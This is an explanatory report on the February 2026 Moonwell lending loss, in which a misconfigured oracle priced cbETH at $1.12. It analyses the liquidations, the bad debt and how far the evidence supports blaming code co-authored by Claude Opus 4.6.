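# The Moonwell loss of February 2026 and the code co-authored by Claude Opus 4.6

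## Crypto lending, price feeds and AI-assisted commits

On 15 February 2026, an update to the crypto lending platform Moonwell took effect and valued the token cbETH at about $1.12, when it was trading at about $2,200. Automated traders took borrowers' cbETH for almost nothing. The platform was left with $1,779,044.83 in unpaid loans, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous write-up on a site that covers crypto losses. The record of the code change listed Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, as a co-author. That credit made the loss a story about "vibe coding", the practice of having an AI write code from plain-language requests with little or no human reading of the result. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* began with the remark that it had been "only a matter of time" before such code caused a significant loss.

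### How a lending protocol works

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets by fixed rules. A lending protocol is a set of these contracts. Users called suppliers deposit crypto assets in pools and earn interest, which is paid by the users who borrow from the pools. Nobody checks a borrower's income or even name, so the only security for a loan is the collateral, other crypto assets that the borrower deposits first and that must be worth more than the loan. People accept these terms mostly because they want cash without selling an asset they expect to rise.

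The collateral factor sets how much a user can borrow against their collateral. RareSkills, a training company for blockchain programmers, suggests that a contract might allow 90% for a very liquid and stable asset, and uses 50% as an example of a more cautious setting. In Moonwell's contracts, the collateral factor also determines when a loan can be liquidated, according to the bug report *Users positions can be directly liquidated when the admin changes the collateralFactorMantissa* (Vulners, 2023).

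At that point anyone may liquidate the loan, which means repaying part of the borrower's debt in exchange for collateral at a discount. The discount is the liquidator's reward, and most liquidators are bots that monitor every loan continuously. *Liquidation*, a page in the documentation of another lending protocol, Notional, gives an example. A user deposits 1 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, when it is worth $2,000, and borrows 1,000 USDC, a token that tracks the dollar. The protocol allows loans of up to 75% of the collateral's value, so the limit is $1,500. When ether falls to $1,300, the limit falls to $975, and the loan is $25 over it.

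Suppose a liquidator takes 40% of the collateral at a 5% discount:

- The liquidator receives 0.4 ether, worth $520, and pays $494 of the debt for it.
- The borrower still has 0.6 ether, worth $780, and still owes $506.
- The loan is back to about 65% of the collateral's value, under the limit.

The liquidator makes $26, the borrower loses $26 and part of the ether holding, and the suppliers' money is safe. Moonwell's version differs in the details. Its code derives from Compound, an older lending protocol. Like Compound, it caps the share of a debt that a liquidator can repay at once, as another bug report, CodeHawks' *`fixUser()` only fully liquidates and ignores Close Factor* (2024), explains.

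Liquidation fails when the collateral runs out before the debt is repaid. If ether had dropped straight to $900 in the example, a liquidator taking all of it at the same discount would have paid $855, leaving $145 of debt with no collateral behind it. The borrower has no reason to repay it. This is bad debt, which *Midnight Liquidation*, from the documentation of another lender, Morpho, defines as "a shortfall that lenders ultimately bear".

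In that example, the price of ether determined the borrowing limit, whether the loan could be liquidated, and how much ether the liquidator received per dollar repaid. A smart contract cannot look up a price on an exchange, so it reads the price from an oracle, a contract that supplies asset prices to other contracts. It uses whatever price it gets unless the developers have added a check. If the price is too low, healthy loans can be liquidated, and liquidators collect far more collateral than they pay for. If it is too high, a borrower can borrow more than the collateral is worth and never repay.

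A lending protocol cannot run without this service. Moonwell operated on a network called Moonriver until Chainlink, the company behind most of its price feeds, decided to stop supplying them there. According to The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026), Moonwell then had to lower every collateral factor on Moonriver to zero, and its closure there became final on 29 January 2026, less than three weeks before the cbETH loss.

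### Moonwell and cbETH

In February 2026 Moonwell was a mid-sized platform running on three networks, Base, Optimism and Moonbeam. Protos put its deposits at around $90 million, down from a peak of $380 million in August 2025, so the bad debt from the cbETH error came to about 2% of deposits. Moonwell had suffered a larger setback in 2022, when thieves took $190 million from the Nomad Bridge, a service for moving tokens between blockchains. Deposits on Moonwell, which then ran only on Moonbeam, dropped from over $100 million to $21 million.

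Moonwell's more recent losses involved prices. During the market crash of 10 October 2025, Chainlink's price feeds for some tokens differed from prices on the Base exchanges, and Moonwell was left with $1.7 million of bad debt. On 4 November an oracle priced one unit of wrsETH, a token whose value follows ether, at 1,649,934 ether, which cost another $3.7 million. The cbETH error in February was the third such incident. *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year* (Harrison, 2026) reports a fourth in August, when an attacker bought up a thinly traded token called MAMO until its price rose sharply, borrowed against it, and left with almost $9 million. The causes varied. The MAMO attacker deliberately moved the market price, whereas in February the market price of cbETH was fine and Moonwell's own calculation was wrong.

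cbETH is a token that the exchange Coinbase issues for staked ether. Ethereum pays rewards to people who lock up ether to help run the network, which is what staking means. Coinbase does this on behalf of customers and gives them cbETH as a tradable claim on the locked ether. The rewards do not arrive as extra tokens. They accumulate inside the claim, so each cbETH gradually becomes worth more ether, and by February 2026 the figure had reached about 1.12. Ether itself was then a little under $2,000. The dollar price of cbETH is the product of the two numbers, roughly $2,200, and the faulty oracle left out the second one.

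Holders of Moonwell's WELL token must approve changes to its price feeds by voting on numbered proposals. One of these, MIP-X43, switched on the faulty price. CoinDesk notes that holders can also lock their WELL in a "Safety Module", a reserve meant to help cover shortfalls. At the time, votes took place on Moonbeam, and holders with WELL on Base had to move it back to Moonbeam to take part, according to Value The Markets' *Moonwell Shifts Governance from Moonbeam to Ethereum Mainnet*.

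An approved change takes effect only after a timelock, a compulsory delay that gives users who dislike the change time to withdraw their money. A proposal on guardian roles, listed on the vote-tracking site Goverland, mentions a 24-hour timelock on decisions sent from the voting chain to another network. According to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted by Protos, the vote and timelock together took five days and "could not be bypassed". The delay protects users if somebody spots a bad proposal in time, but it also holds up the correction of one already in force.

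Only a market's supply and borrow caps can be changed quickly. These limit how much of an asset users can deposit or borrow in total, and certain guardians may change them without a vote. When Gauntlet, a firm that manages risk for lending protocols, asked for that role, it explained that market conditions can change faster than a three-day vote and a timelock allow. Caps restrict only new deposits and loans. They do not affect the price or prevent anyone from liquidating an existing loan.

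### Commits, pull requests and the co-author line

Moonwell keeps its code in public on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. Programmers save changes there as commits, which record the lines they added or removed and a short message about the purpose. To propose adding commits to the shared code, a programmer opens a pull request, which others can read, comment on and send back. If the reviewers are satisfied, someone merges the commits into the shared code. At Moonwell, a merged change of this kind would not affect users until the token holders had voted and the timelock had run out.

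A commit message can also name a second author. The convention suits two people who wrote something together, and AI coding tools have adopted it. The message in Moonwell's case contained the words "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.6". This line applies to the whole commit and does not by itself show which parts the model wrote and which the person wrote.

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, ten days before the loss, in a post that The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic introduces the Claude Opus 4.6 model* (2026) reproduces. On its release page, Anthropic called it an upgrade of "our smartest model" and reported the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test in which an AI carries out programming tasks on its own. The company also said the model worked more reliably in large codebases and had better code review and debugging skills "to catch its own mistakes". These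 claims were about the model in general, and a high average on programming tests is little evidence of whether it will notice one wrong price feed in one pull request. Anthropic has since replaced the model several times, and its current page for the Opus line presents Opus 5.5.

### Timeline

Times are in UTC.

- **Early February 2026.** A core contributor to Moonwell submits pull request 578. It switches on OEV wrappers in the remaining markets on Base and Optimism. These are contracts around a price feed that let the protocol keep part of the profit liquidators make from price updates. The commits that name Claude Opus 4.6 can hardly be older than the model's release on 5 February. Reviewers approve the change and it becomes part of the shared code.
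- **Before 15 February.** WELL holders pass MIP-X43 with 99.1% in favour. If the proposal took the usual five days, voting opened around 10 February.
- **15 February, 18:01.** MIP-X43 takes effect and the oracle begins to report cbETH at about $1.12. The first liquidations come in the same block, the batch of transactions that the network processes together.
- **15 February, about 18:05.** Anthias Labs, Moonwell's risk manager, notices the price and cuts the borrow cap for cbETH to 0.01. Liquidations of existing loans continue, because a corrected price needs a new vote and timelock.
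- **17 February.** Pashov, an auditor of smart contracts, publicly connects the loss with vibe coding through Claude Opus 4.6, as ForkLog reports.
- **18 February.** The period for which Moonwell later offers compensation ends. It starts on 14 February, a day before the update took effect.
- **19 February.** The press reports a recovery proposal for about 181 borrowers, whose net losses Moonwell puts at $2.68 million. That figure measures the collateral they lost beyond the debt it paid off, so it is separate from the bad debt. The plan still needs two votes, as *Moonwell Introduces Recovery Plan And DAO Consolidation Strategy After Oracle Misconfiguration Incident* (2026) explains: one by holders of MFAM, the token that governed the closed Moonriver branch, and one by holders of WELL.

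## How cbETH came to be priced at $1.12

MIP-X43 was a routine measure to earn revenue from liquidations. It changed where Moonwell got its prices for many markets at once, including cbETH.

### What MIP-X43 was for

A Chainlink price feed publishes a new price only when the market has moved by more than a set percentage or a set time has passed without an update (Sevim and Torres, *Signals and Spoils*, 2026). Between updates, a lending protocol keeps using the old price. When the new price arrives, loans that were safe a moment earlier may become open to liquidation, and the first bot to act collects the discount. In the earlier example of a loan against 1 ether, the update to $1,300 let the first liquidator collect $26. Profit that a price update makes available in this way is called oracle extractable value, or OEV.

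Bots compete hard for liquidations. On 10 October 2025, the day of the market crash, Sevim and Torres counted 53 liquidators on Base at the lending protocol Aave alone. On Base, Optimism and a third network, Arbitrum, 39% of Aave's successful liquidations were speculative, meaning that a bot anticipated a new price and sent its transaction early so that it might land right after the update. The lending protocol earns nothing from this race. According to Chainlink's *Introducing Smart Value Recapture (SVR)*, the profit goes to the bot operators and to the builders and validators who assemble and confirm blocks.

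An OEV wrapper sits between the protocol and the feed to divert part of that profit to the protocol. The wrapper usually passes on the feed's number unchanged, but when a new price comes in, it can hold the price back for a few seconds and let a liquidator pay to use it early.

Moonwell had used such wrappers since February 2025. Two months before that, PGov, in *Evaluating OEV Solutions for Moonwell*, had put three competing designs to WELL holders. The one that Moonwell adopted on Base and Optimism came from the developer Solidity Labs, and it worked with the Chainlink feeds that Moonwell already had. It delayed new prices by ten seconds. A liquidator could skip the wait for a fee, which the wrapper calculated as:

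(gas price the liquidator offers − network's minimum gas price) × a fixed multiplier

Gas is the unit in which a network charges for computation, so the fee depended on how much the liquidator bid for a quick transaction, not on the size of the liquidation. Connor (2025), in *Upgrade Moonwell's Liquidation Incentive Recapture on Optimism's ETH/USD Market*, objected that a higher multiplier could lead to a charge of $1,000 for a reward of $500, which nobody would pay. In practice, by Connor's figures, the wrappers collected only $7.55 of the roughly $635,000 in extractable profit that Moonwell liquidations on the two networks produced up to 7 July 2025. On Base, only 223 of 7,515 liquidations used early access, at an average fee of about three cents each.

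Connor worked for API3, which was selling a rival auction-based system, and Moonwell's voters rejected his proposal. But his figures came from public dashboards, and they suggest why Moonwell would want to improve its wrappers. The title of a commit in Moonwell's code, *Merge branch 'main' into fix/oev-wrapper*, shows that the developers went back to work on them. The version in MIP-X43 may have charged a different fee.

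The change covered many markets because a wrapper earns money only from the feed it wraps. For a similar product, *OEV Recapture on Morpho Blue markets by Oval* recommends a separate wrapper for every supported feed in a market. Solidity Labs had planned to start with ether on Optimism and then expand. According to Rekt, pull request 578 completed that expansion.

Installing one takes little new code. Each market reads its price from a contract on the blockchain, and the contract's address is a setting that can be changed. A proposal to install Oval wrappers at Aave describes two steps: deploy a wrapper that points to the existing Chainlink feed, then change the market's oracle address from the feed to the wrapper. Doing this across two networks is largely a matter of matching each market with the right source. The source is obvious for ether or USDC, since a single feed gives the dollar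 price, but cbETH needed two feeds.

### The missing factor

Written as a formula, the dollar price of cbETH is:

cbETH/USD = cbETH/ETH × ETH/USD

Ether cancels out and leaves dollars per cbETH. On 15 February the calculation should have been 1.12 × $1,964, or about $2,200.

Moonwell's oracle did not multiply the cbETH/ETH exchange rate by the dollar price of ether. "The oracle used only the raw cbETH/ETH exchange rate," according to the post-mortem that Protos quotes. Moonwell therefore read 1.12 ether as $1.12, which was too low by a factor of 1,964, the price of ether in dollars. Because the oracle ignored that price, Moonwell would still have valued cbETH at $1.12 if ether had doubled that evening.

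Lending protocols usually do this multiplication in a composite oracle, a contract that combines two or more feeds into one price. Moonwell has had one for years. *Contracts V2 Updates*, an audit of Moonwell's contracts by the security firm Halborn, lists a file named ChainlinkCompositeOracle.sol and a separate ChainlinkOracle.sol. Other lenders do the same. Morpho's *chainlink oracle adapter* gives the example of WBTC, a token that represents bitcoin. One feed gives the price of WBTC in bitcoin, a second gives the price of bitcoin in ether, and the oracle combines them.

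A wrapper can go in several places in such a chain, and not all of them are safe:

| Arrangement | Price of one cbETH |
|---|---|
| Composite oracle, no wrapper | 1.12 × 1,964 = about 2,200 |
| Composite oracle, with a wrapper around its ETH/USD feed | 1.12 × 1,964 = about 2,200 |
| Wrapper around the whole composite oracle | about 2,200 |
| Wrapper around the cbETH/ETH feed, no composite oracle | 1.12 |

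The second arrangement would capture most of the available profit, because nearly all sudden moves in the dollar price of cbETH come from ether, while the exchange rate between the two rises slowly with staking rewards. Only the last arrangement fits Moonwell's description. The wrapper would have correctly passed on the number it received, but no later step multiplied that number by the price of ether.

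### Why the software could not detect the wrong unit

Contracts get a price from a Chainlink feed by calling a function named latestRoundData(). The answer is an integer. Solidity, the language of Moonwell's contracts, has no practical support for fractions, so programmers store a fractional number as a large integer and record separately how many of its digits come after the decimal point. With 18 decimal places, a common choice, the two candidate prices look like this:

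- 1.12 becomes 1,120,000,000,000,000,000.
- 2,200 becomes 2,200,000,000,000,000,000,000.

Both have the type int256, a signed 256-bit integer with no unit attached. The first number could be in ether, dollars or euros, depending on the feed it came from, and the contract's only record of the unit is the feed's address. Solidity lets programmers define separate types for dollars and ether, but the feed would still return a plain integer, so separate types would have helped only if somebody had labelled this feed correctly.

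This uniformity is deliberate. Morpho's documentation describes an adapter that presents the exchange rate between two staking tokens, wstETH and stETH, in the same format as any Chainlink feed. A composite oracle can then handle exchange rates and market prices in the same way. The disadvantage is that an exchange rate can also be supplied where a final dollar price is required.

Many other address mistakes would have been easier to notice. If the cbETH setting had pointed to a contract that was not a price feed, the call would have failed and the market would have had no price. An empty feed might have returned zero, and according to Rekt, pull request 578 included a check that each answer was greater than zero. An answer of 1.12 passes that check. It is also a plausible dollar price for some tokens, such as EURC, which tracks the euro and has its own Moonwell market. Rejecting $1.12 for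 cbETH would have required comparing it with an approximate expected price, and neither the tests nor the live contracts contained such a check.

### Where the error was

The exchange rate of 1.12 was accurate, and the error came from treating it as a price in dollars. Some news reports could leave the impression that Chainlink had supplied a bad price. Cryptonewz (2026), for instance, traced the problem to a proposal that "enabled new Chainlink oracle configurations", but those configurations were Moonwell's. Chainlink publishes a feed on Base that matches the one in the post-mortem. Its page, Chainlink's *cbETH-ETH Exchange Rate*, gives the product sub-type as "Exchange rate" and the quote asset as ether, so 1.12 was the correct value for that feed. Moonwell may have used this feed or an equivalent one, but the rate was accurate in either case.

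The wrsETH loss of November 2025 had a different cause: the exchange rate itself was wrong. Rekt attributes both losses to a missing ETH/USD multiplier, but that omission would have priced wrsETH near $1, and the oracle reported 1,649,934 ether. A rule requiring one staking token to be worth between 1 and 2 ether would have caught the November error but not the February one.

Protos and Rekt both trace the error to pull request 578 in Moonwell's code, which changed four files. Moonwell said in a statement reproduced by Binance that the issue was "isolated to the cbETH Core Market on Base". The post-mortem calls the fault a "misconfiguration". Neither Protos nor Rekt names the file, the feed or the address, so it is not established which entry was wrong.

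The evidence favours a wrong configuration entry over faulty contract logic. Binance's phrase "incorrect oracle formula" fits either explanation, since an oracle that uses one feed instead of two has the wrong formula whatever the cause. Moonwell's choice of word is stronger evidence because its developers knew the code. The pull request also supports a configuration error. Rekt reports that one change in it handled the case in which "two configs share the same oracle", which implies that the deployment worked through a set of configurations, each with its own oracle. A general fault in the wrapper's logic would probably have affected more than one market.

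That last argument has a gap, because most markets need only one feed and would have shown correct prices even if the wrapper could not handle two. Connor had complained in July 2025 that the Solidity Labs wrapper did not support "hybrid feeds", his term for prices like wstETH/USD that combine several sources. cbETH/USD is also such a price. The limitation has a plausible technical cause. To delay a price, a wrapper must be able to fall back on the previous one, and a composite oracle that calculates its answer on request may not have one stored. If the limitation still applied in February 2026, a developer who wanted a wrapper on every market would have had an incentive to give it the plain cbETH/ETH feed, which it could read. It is unknown whether the revised wrapper had overcome the problem, so this explanation of the mistake is still a guess.

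A simpler slip is just as possible. Moonwell keeps a list of contract addresses for each network, with a name for each. In the commit from the wrapper branch, the list for Base contains these two entries for wrsETH:

- CHAINLINK_wrsETH_ETH_EXCHANGE_RATE
- CHAINLINK_wrsETH_COMPOSITE_ORACLE

Judging by the names, the first returns ether and the second is the finished price. If the entries for cbETH followed the same pattern, choosing the wrong one of two similar names would have been enough to cause the error. The code would have compiled and run normally with either name.

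## How the wrong price turned into losses

The $1.12 price let people profit at other users' expense in two ways. Liquidators could take borrowers' cbETH for about a dollar per token. Other users could deposit a little collateral and borrow a lot of cbETH, because Moonwell's contracts valued the debt at almost nothing. Liquidation caused more damage overall, but over-borrowing probably caused more of the bad debt.

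### Liquidation at a dollar per token

Anyone may liquidate a Moonwell loan once the debt exceeds the borrowing limit, which for a single type of collateral is:

borrowing limit = amount of collateral × reported price × collateral factor

*Gauntlet's BASE Recommendations (2023-11-07)* (RYuOza, 2023) lists the collateral factor for cbETH at the time as 75% and recommends 76%. Suppose a borrower has deposited 1 cbETH and owes $1,000. At 76% and the true price of $2,200, the borrowing limit is $1,672, so the loan is safe. At the wrong price of $1.12, the limit is 85 cents. Moonwell may have changed the collateral factor by February 2026, but even 100% would have given a limit of only $1.12, so no collateral factor would have kept this loan within its limit.

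The next step is to work out how much collateral a repayment buys. The blogger cursedid0l sets out the rule in Compound's code, from which Moonwell's derives. For a debt in dollars, it comes to:

collateral taken = debt repaid × liquidation incentive ÷ reported price of the collateral

*Gauntlet's Initial Recommendations for Moonwell on BASE and Cap Gaurdianship*, a 2023 Moonwell Governance vote on the settings for the launch on Base, lists a liquidation incentive of 1.1 for every asset, which gives the liquidator a 10% bonus. If that still applied, a bot had to repay $1.12 ÷ 1.1, or about $1.02, to take 1 cbETH. At the correct price, it would have had to repay $2,000.

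After one repayment of $1.02, the example looks like this:

- The bot has cbETH worth $2,200, a gain of about $2,199.
- The borrower has lost $1,200, the difference between the collateral and the loan. The borrower still has the $1,000 from the loan.
- The lenders are still owed about $999, and the collateral is gone.

The bot's gain equals the borrower's loss plus the lenders' loss. (Compound's design also sends a small share of the seized collateral to the protocol, which the example leaves out.)

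Moonwell's cap on repayments, the close factor, did not prevent this. In Compound, a liquidator can repay at most 50% of a debt in one transaction. *Why Compound V2's Close Factor Caps Liquidations at 50%* (Carlos, 2026) explains that the limit gives borrowers a chance to repay or add collateral between liquidations. But it limits the debt repaid, not the collateral taken. Normally, limiting the repayment also limits the collateral taken, because the liquidator pays nearly full value for it. On 15 February, a bot could take all the collateral by repaying about 0.1% of the $1,000 loan. The permitted $500 would have bought about 491 cbETH if the borrower had owned that much.

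Borrowers with several kinds of collateral could lose all of it, even though Moonwell mispriced only the cbETH. Suppose the same borrower also has $1,000 of USDC on deposit, with a collateral factor of 80%. The true limit is $2,472, but the faulty price cuts it to about $801, below the $1,000 debt. After a bot takes the cbETH for $1.02, the loan is still over the limit, so liquidators can take the USDC as well. They pay the normal price for it, about 91 cents of debt for each dollar of USDC, which pays off $909 and leaves about $90 of bad debt. With $1,500 of USDC instead, the limit would have stayed above $1,000 and the borrower would have lost nothing.

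Liquidators took 1,096.317 cbETH, according to Moonwell. Cryptonewz values it at $2.44 million and says liquidators repaid about $1 of debt per token, which fits the formula. At $1.02 per token, they paid off only about $1,100 of debt in total. At the correct price, they would have had to pay off almost $2.2 million to take the same collateral.

### Borrowing cbETH against almost nothing

The over-borrowers did not need to own any cbETH. They deposited some other asset, which Moonwell priced correctly, and borrowed cbETH against it:

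cbETH borrowed = value of collateral × its collateral factor ÷ reported price of cbETH

Suppose a user deposits $100 of USDC. The launch settings that voters approved in 2023 gave USDC a collateral factor of 80%, so the user can borrow $80 worth of any asset that Moonwell lends. At the true price, that is about 0.036 cbETH. At the wrong price of $1.12, it is about 71 cbETH, which the user can sell elsewhere for about $157,000. The user then gives up the $100 deposit by not repaying the loan.

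Until somebody corrects the price, this loan appears sound because Moonwell's contracts show a debt of $80 against $100 of collateral. At the correct price, the debt is $157,000, and the lenders can recover at most $100. The users who supplied the cbETH bear the loss, whereas in a liquidation it falls on whoever supplied the asset that the borrower owed.

The pool's available cbETH and Moonwell's borrow cap limited how much over-borrowers could take. At the launch on Base, Moonwell Governance listed a cap of 1,500 cbETH. It set caps in tokens and gave dollar values only for reference, so a price error would not have raised them. At the faulty price, a $3 million cap set in dollars would have allowed loans of more than 2.6 million cbETH. Over-borrowing stopped after about four minutes, when Anthias Labs cut the cap to nearly zero.

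### Which route left more bad debt

Rekt lists the unpaid loans by the asset that borrowers owed. WETH is ether in the form of a standard token.

| Asset owed | Bad debt | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|
| cbETH | $1,033,393 | 58% |
| WETH | $478,998 | 27% |
| USDC | $232,584 | 13% |
| Eight other assets | $34,066 | 2% |
| Total | $1,779,044.83 | 100% |

The last line before the total is mostly debt in three assets: about $11,600 in EURC, $11,400 in cbBTC and $7,900 in cbXRP. The other five assets (DAI, USDS, AERO, MORPHO and wstETH) add about $3,100. The lines sum to about $4 less than the total because they omit the cents.

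Rekt describes the over-borrowers as a "smaller number of users" who came after the liquidation bots, but the table suggests they caused more than half of the bad debt. An over-borrower leaves a debt in cbETH, while a liquidated borrower had cbETH as collateral and usually owed something else, such as ether or dollars. If that holds for nearly everyone, over-borrowing caused the bad debt in cbETH, which is 58% of the total, and liquidation caused the bad debt in the table's other ten lines.

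The inference would fail if many liquidated borrowers had also owed cbETH. There are three groups who might have:

- Some users had already borrowed cbETH against other assets, such as USDC. The faulty price made their debts look smaller and their loans safer, so nobody could liquidate them because of it.
- Others may have both deposited and borrowed cbETH. The reported value of their collateral and their debt fell by the same proportion, so a safe loan remained safe.
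- A user with cbETH as collateral might have owed cbETH and a second asset, such as USDC. The USDC debt would have exposed the loan to liquidation. A bot could have taken the collateral and left the cbETH debt unpaid.

Only the last group would add to the cbETH line through liquidation. That combination is unusual, and it would take a large amount of it to account for half of the $1,033,393.

The size of the liquidated loans supports the same conclusion. At $2,200 each, the 1,096 cbETH that liquidators took was worth about $2.41 million. If liquidation had caused all $1.78 million of bad debt, borrowers would have owed 74% of the value of that collateral on average, close to the most they could borrow. Without the bad debt in cbETH, the figure is 31%, which leaves a safety margin typical of many borrowers. This evidence is weaker because some people deposit cbETH and borrow ether to buy more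 cbETH, often staying near the limit on purpose, and because other borrowers had further collateral that covered part of their debt, so their loans do not appear in full among the bad debts.

Over-borrowing therefore probably caused most of the bad debt, but proving it would require checking the individual loans, which are public on the blockchain, rather than just the asset totals. A few users could have been enough. At $2,200 per token, the cbETH line corresponds to about 470 cbETH. With a collateral factor of 80%, borrowing that much at the faulty price required only about $660 of collateral.

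### How the published figures fit together

News reports give three main figures for the damage, and each measures something different:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $1,779,044.83 | Unpaid loans without enough collateral behind them, from liquidation and over-borrowing |
| 1,096.317 cbETH, worth $2.44 million | Collateral that liquidators took, by Moonwell's early count |
| $2.68 million | Net losses of about 181 borrowers from liquidations between 14 and 18 February |

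DailyCoin's *$1.8M Gone in Minutes* wrongly equates the seized cbETH with the shortfall of about $1.8 million. The seized tokens were worth over $600,000 more than the shortfall, and most of the shortfall probably came from cbETH that other people borrowed.

The $2.68 million comes from Moonwell's recovery proposal. Moonwell valued all the cbETH that each borrower lost at $2,200 per token and subtracted the debt that liquidators had repaid, but not the debt that the borrower still owed (MEXC, *Moonwell Proposes $2.68M Recovery Plan After cbETH Liquidation Incident Harms 181 Borrowers*, 2026).

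The net losses therefore overlap with the bad debt. In the example of the $1,000 loan, Moonwell's method gives a net loss of $2,200 − $1.02, or about $2,199, which includes the $999 that the borrower still owes. If the borrower repays the $999, the borrower loses $2,199 and the lenders lose nothing. If not, the borrower loses $1,200 and the lenders lose $999, which is the same total. Adding the $999 of bad debt to the net loss would give almost $3,200, although the bot took only one token worth $2,200.

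The same double counting occurs in the full figures, but only for the bad debt that liquidation left. Adding $1.78 million to $2.68 million gives $4.46 million. If the ten lines other than cbETH all came from liquidation, about $746,000 of that sum counts the same money twice. Taking it out leaves roughly $3.7 million as the combined loss of borrowers and lenders:

- Liquidators gained about $2.68 million.
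- Over-borrowers gained about $1.03 million.

This estimate depends on the cbETH line coming almost entirely from over-borrowing. It is about twice the $1.78 million that most reports gave as the loss. Catenaa (2026) correctly labels that figure as bad debt, but *Weekly Web3 Security Incident Roundup* (2026), from the blockchain security firm BlockSec, lists it under "Estimated Loss". Bad debt leaves out the equity of the borrowers whose collateral the bots took. That equity was probably the larger amount, at about $1.9 million.

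The $2.44 million and the $2.68 million also overlap, since both cover liquidated cbETH. The difference between them is larger than it appears, because the lower figure uses a higher implied price of about $2,226 per token, compared with $2,200 in the recovery proposal. At $2,200, Moonwell's first count of 1,096 cbETH gives net losses of $2.41 million after subtracting repayments of $1.02 per token. Net losses of $2.68 million would require about 1,219 cbETH, or 122 more than that first count.

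The likely reason is that liquidators took more cbETH after the first count. The faulty price stayed in force while a correction went through governance, and borrowers with cbETH collateral were still exposed. Cryptonewz was already reporting the count of 1,096.317 on 18 February, the last day of the period covered by the recovery proposal.

Ordinary liquidations are a much less likely explanation. The period begins on 14 February, a day before the error, so it could include some loans that bots liquidated at the correct price. But with a 10% bonus, the borrower in an ordinary liquidation loses only about $200 per cbETH. Bots would have had to take roughly 1,350 cbETH in ordinary liquidations to account for the missing $270,000, which is more than the first count shows they took at the faulty price.

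The $2.68 million averages about $14,800, or between six and seven cbETH, for each of the 181 borrowers. Individual losses could be much larger or smaller.

### Why this was not a theft in the usual sense

Moonwell's own update set the wrong price after a public vote. Nobody broke in, stole a password or tricked the contracts into accepting a false price. The liquidators then used a function that is open to everyone and that the platform relies on to protect its lenders. Rekt describes the result as a series of liquidations "operating exactly as designed, on a price that was catastrophically wrong". Several parties took the profits, so there was no single attacker to trace.

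In February the price was already wrong, and the over-borrowers took loans that they had no reason to repay. The MAMO attacker took such loans in August too, but first had to create the wrong price, as The Defiant's *Moonwell Loses $8.7 Million To MAMO Price Manipulation On Base* reports.

BlockSec counts the February case among the week's "attack incidents" but classifies it as "Misconfiguration". "Attack" is misleading for the liquidation bots. Their operators had programmed them in advance to liquidate any loan over its limit, and the first liquidations came in the same block as the update, too soon for a person to have noticed the error and decided to exploit it. "Attack" fits the over-borrowers better. Someone who deposits $100 and withdraws $157,000 worth of cbETH can hardly mistake it for a normal loan, and a program that does so automatically must have been written to look for such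 errors.

Rekt also asserts that the bots "did nothing illegal", but this is an anonymous writer's opinion. Even if a smart contract permits a transaction, the person who made it may not be legally entitled to keep the money. A court might well judge someone who deliberately over-borrowed more harshly than the operator of a liquidation bot.

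## What the code record shows about Claude's part

Reports on the loss claim, often in the same article, that Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the change that contained the error, that it wrote the error, and that it did not notice the error. There is good evidence that Claude worked on the change. The evidence that it wrote the error is much weaker, because the accounts do not identify the commit that gave cbETH the wrong price source.

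### Pashov's post and its evidence

Protos traces the pricing error to pull request 578, which changed four files, and reports that Claude co-authored the pull request. Claude could have done so without writing the error, since a pull request can contain many commits, each with many edits.

Pashov went further, posting on 17 February that "Claude Opus 4.6 wrote vulnerable code, leading to a smart contract exploit," according to ForkLog. He asked whether this was the first hack of "vibe-coded Solidity code". As evidence, he cited commits in the project's pull requests that Claude had co-authored, and he gave the news site Cointelegraph the same reason. Co-authorship is good evidence that the developer used Claude for the work, but it does not show that Claude wrote the lines containing the error. Pashov did not say in the post which commit contained it. He soon added that a human decides on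 and reviews what an AI writes.

The attribution to Claude spread quickly. According to Rekt, Cos, the founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, called the co-author line a "highlight" of the vulnerability and remarked that this was Claude's newest and strongest model. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the case in its AI incident monitor as *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), with an AI-generated summary. Web3 Is Going Just Great, a running log of crypto failures, gives a more careful account in *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*.

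The wording differs in ways that matter:

| Source | Wording | Claim about Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Pashov, in ForkLog | "wrote vulnerable code" | It wrote the error |
| OECD | "co-authored faulty code" | It helped to write the error, or other code in the same change |
| Rekt | "did not flag" the error, and later "The AI made the error" | It overlooked the error, and it wrote the error |
| Protos | "co-authored by Claude Opus 4.6" | It worked on the same change |
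| Web3 Is Going Just Great | "at least partially developed by an AI tool" | It worked on the same change |

These are not five independent findings. As far as the accounts give any evidence of Claude's involvement, it is the co-author line.

They also differ on how many commits had the co-author line. Pashov referred to several, while Rekt describes a single commit that passed review and went to a vote. Both could be right, because GitHub can combine a pull request's commits into one when merging it, and the combined commit can keep the original co-author lines. If Moonwell merged pull request 578 this way, a single line would apply to the changes in all four files, even if Claude had worked on only one of them. The pull request's page would still list the original commits separately.

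### How the line gets into a commit

The co-author line most likely came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A developer describes a task in plain language, and the tool reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and can save the result as a commit. By default, it adds a co-author line to every commit it makes (Velazquez, 2026, *You can disable AI attribution in Claude Code commits*). The line names the model that made the commit, according to a guide by VelvetShark.

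Users can change or remove this text. In a copy of the tool's settings reference hosted by brewpirate, the default is a link to Claude Code followed by "Co-Authored-By:", the model's name and an Anthropic email address. An empty setting removes the line, and an example in the reference replaces it with wording that credits only "AI". The line in Moonwell's commits had the default form, which suggests that the contributor had not changed the setting. The tool adds the default line without anyone having to decide whether Claude did enough to deserve credit.

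The line is ordinary text, so a person can also type it. *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (2025), a post on a developer's blog, recommends naming "Claude Code" as the author of the tool's commits. The developer would use their own name only for commits they write by hand, adding a co-author line where it applies. Readers of the project's history could then tell the two kinds of commit apart. With the default settings, the human is listed as the author and Claude as the co-author, however they divided the work.

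The same co-author line can therefore result from different ways of working. A developer might write a change by hand and ask Claude Code only to save it with a suitable message. Or they might request the whole change in one sentence and never read the code, which, unlike the first case, would be vibe coding.

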